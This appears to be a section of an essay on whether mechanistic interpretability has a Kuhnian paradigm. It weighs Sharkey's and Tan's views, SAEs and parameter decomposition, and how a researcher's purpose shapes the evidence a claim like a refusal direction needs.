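The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the concepts, methods and standards that the members of a field share. Before a field has a paradigm, its researchers collect facts and often draw incompatible conclusions from them. Once the field has one, researchers solve problems within it until unexplained results accumulate and provoke a crisis, which may lead to a new paradigm. Since a paradigm includes standards for what counts as a contribution, a field that has one should have some agreement about evidence.

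Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability, though often called pre-paradigmatic, inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling thought with networks of simple units. Neuroscientists disabled parts of the brain with heat or cold, and looked for the stimuli that most excited a neuron, long before anyone used equivalent methods on transformers.

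Within this paradigm, Sharkey sees two waves. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers could contribute just by showing that networks contained understandable structure. That wave ended in a crisis over polysemantic neurons. The second began in 2022 and produced SAEs. Sharkey thinks it entered a crisis too, in 2025, because researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature, larger dictionaries kept splitting features into parts, and SAEs had given mixed results on practical tasks.

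If Sharkey is right, the field had a paradigm but no agreed test for causal claims. Most of the contributions he describes show that a neuron or feature, such as one that responds to Donald Trump, seems to represent something interesting. He also lists interventions among the inherited methods, but a commenter with a background in neuroscience pointed out that increasing or reducing something to see what happens is basic to nearly every science. The use of ablation is therefore weak evidence that the field has a neuroscientific paradigm or a standard specific to interpretability.

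Sharkey hopes that a third wave might grow out of parameter decomposition, but says these are early ideas that don't yet amount to one. The method splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. It looks for components that researchers can ablate without changing the output on any input that doesn't use them. Ablation would then help define a mechanism as well as test for one. Adam Shai asked why splitting weights was fundamentally different from splitting activations. Another reader expected the method to produce some components that people could explain and a large one that they couldn't.

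A year before Sharkey's post, Daniel Tan argued in *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) that a paradigm should have good evidence, apply widely and give researchers something to build on. He scored several candidates out of 5. He gave superposition 3 for its evidence, partly because neurons with several meanings could have causes other than superposition. He gave his highest scores to Anthropic's 2021 mathematical description of transformer circuits, but found it too low-level for most of the questions people ask, just as chemistry is too low-level for finding out whether an animal has goals.

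Sharkey and Tan are both dissatisfied with the field's basic ideas, and differ mainly over whether a bad paradigm still counts as a paradigm. Sharkey acknowledges that the question is subjective, and that someone who sees mechanistic interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call the field pre-paradigmatic. He also doubts that the answer should affect what researchers do.

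### Which disputes depend on the purpose

Some of the arguments about tests would disappear if researchers said what a result was for, just as a definition would settle most of the argument about paradigms. For example, the claim that one direction controls refusal needs different evidence for different uses. An engineer who wants to change how often a model refuses may only need to know that the edit works, has few side effects and does better than rewriting the prompt. A scientist who claims that this direction normally determines whether the model refuses must also rule out dormant pathways and find out what sets the direction's value. Someone who has to guarantee that the model never complies with any of a fixed set of requests needs a check or proof that covers them all, however faithful the explanation is on average.

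These researchers can accept one another's results without contradicting themselves. Casper's engineering standard is compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition as long as nobody cites a successful repair as proof of a mechanism, or concludes that a repair is the best available because the mechanism has been correctly identified. Casper, Nanda and Sharkey all co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, so differences like theirs don't prevent people from sharing a research agenda.

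Other disagreements would remain even if researchers agreed on what the evidence is for. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that networks have explanations short enough for people to use, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that the important algorithms are understandable. Their disagreement is about what networks are like. Makelov's and Wu's teams would also still disagree about the direction through the dormant neuron, because both already want to know how the network computes its answer.

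Stating a purpose would not completely reconcile Nanda and Gao either. Both want methods that will help keep future AI systems safe. Nanda's team expect success on tasks with today's most advanced models to be the best guide to what will work on those systems. Gao expects methods to fail without warning unless people understand why they work. To find out who is right, researchers would have to see which methods still work on models quite unlike today's.
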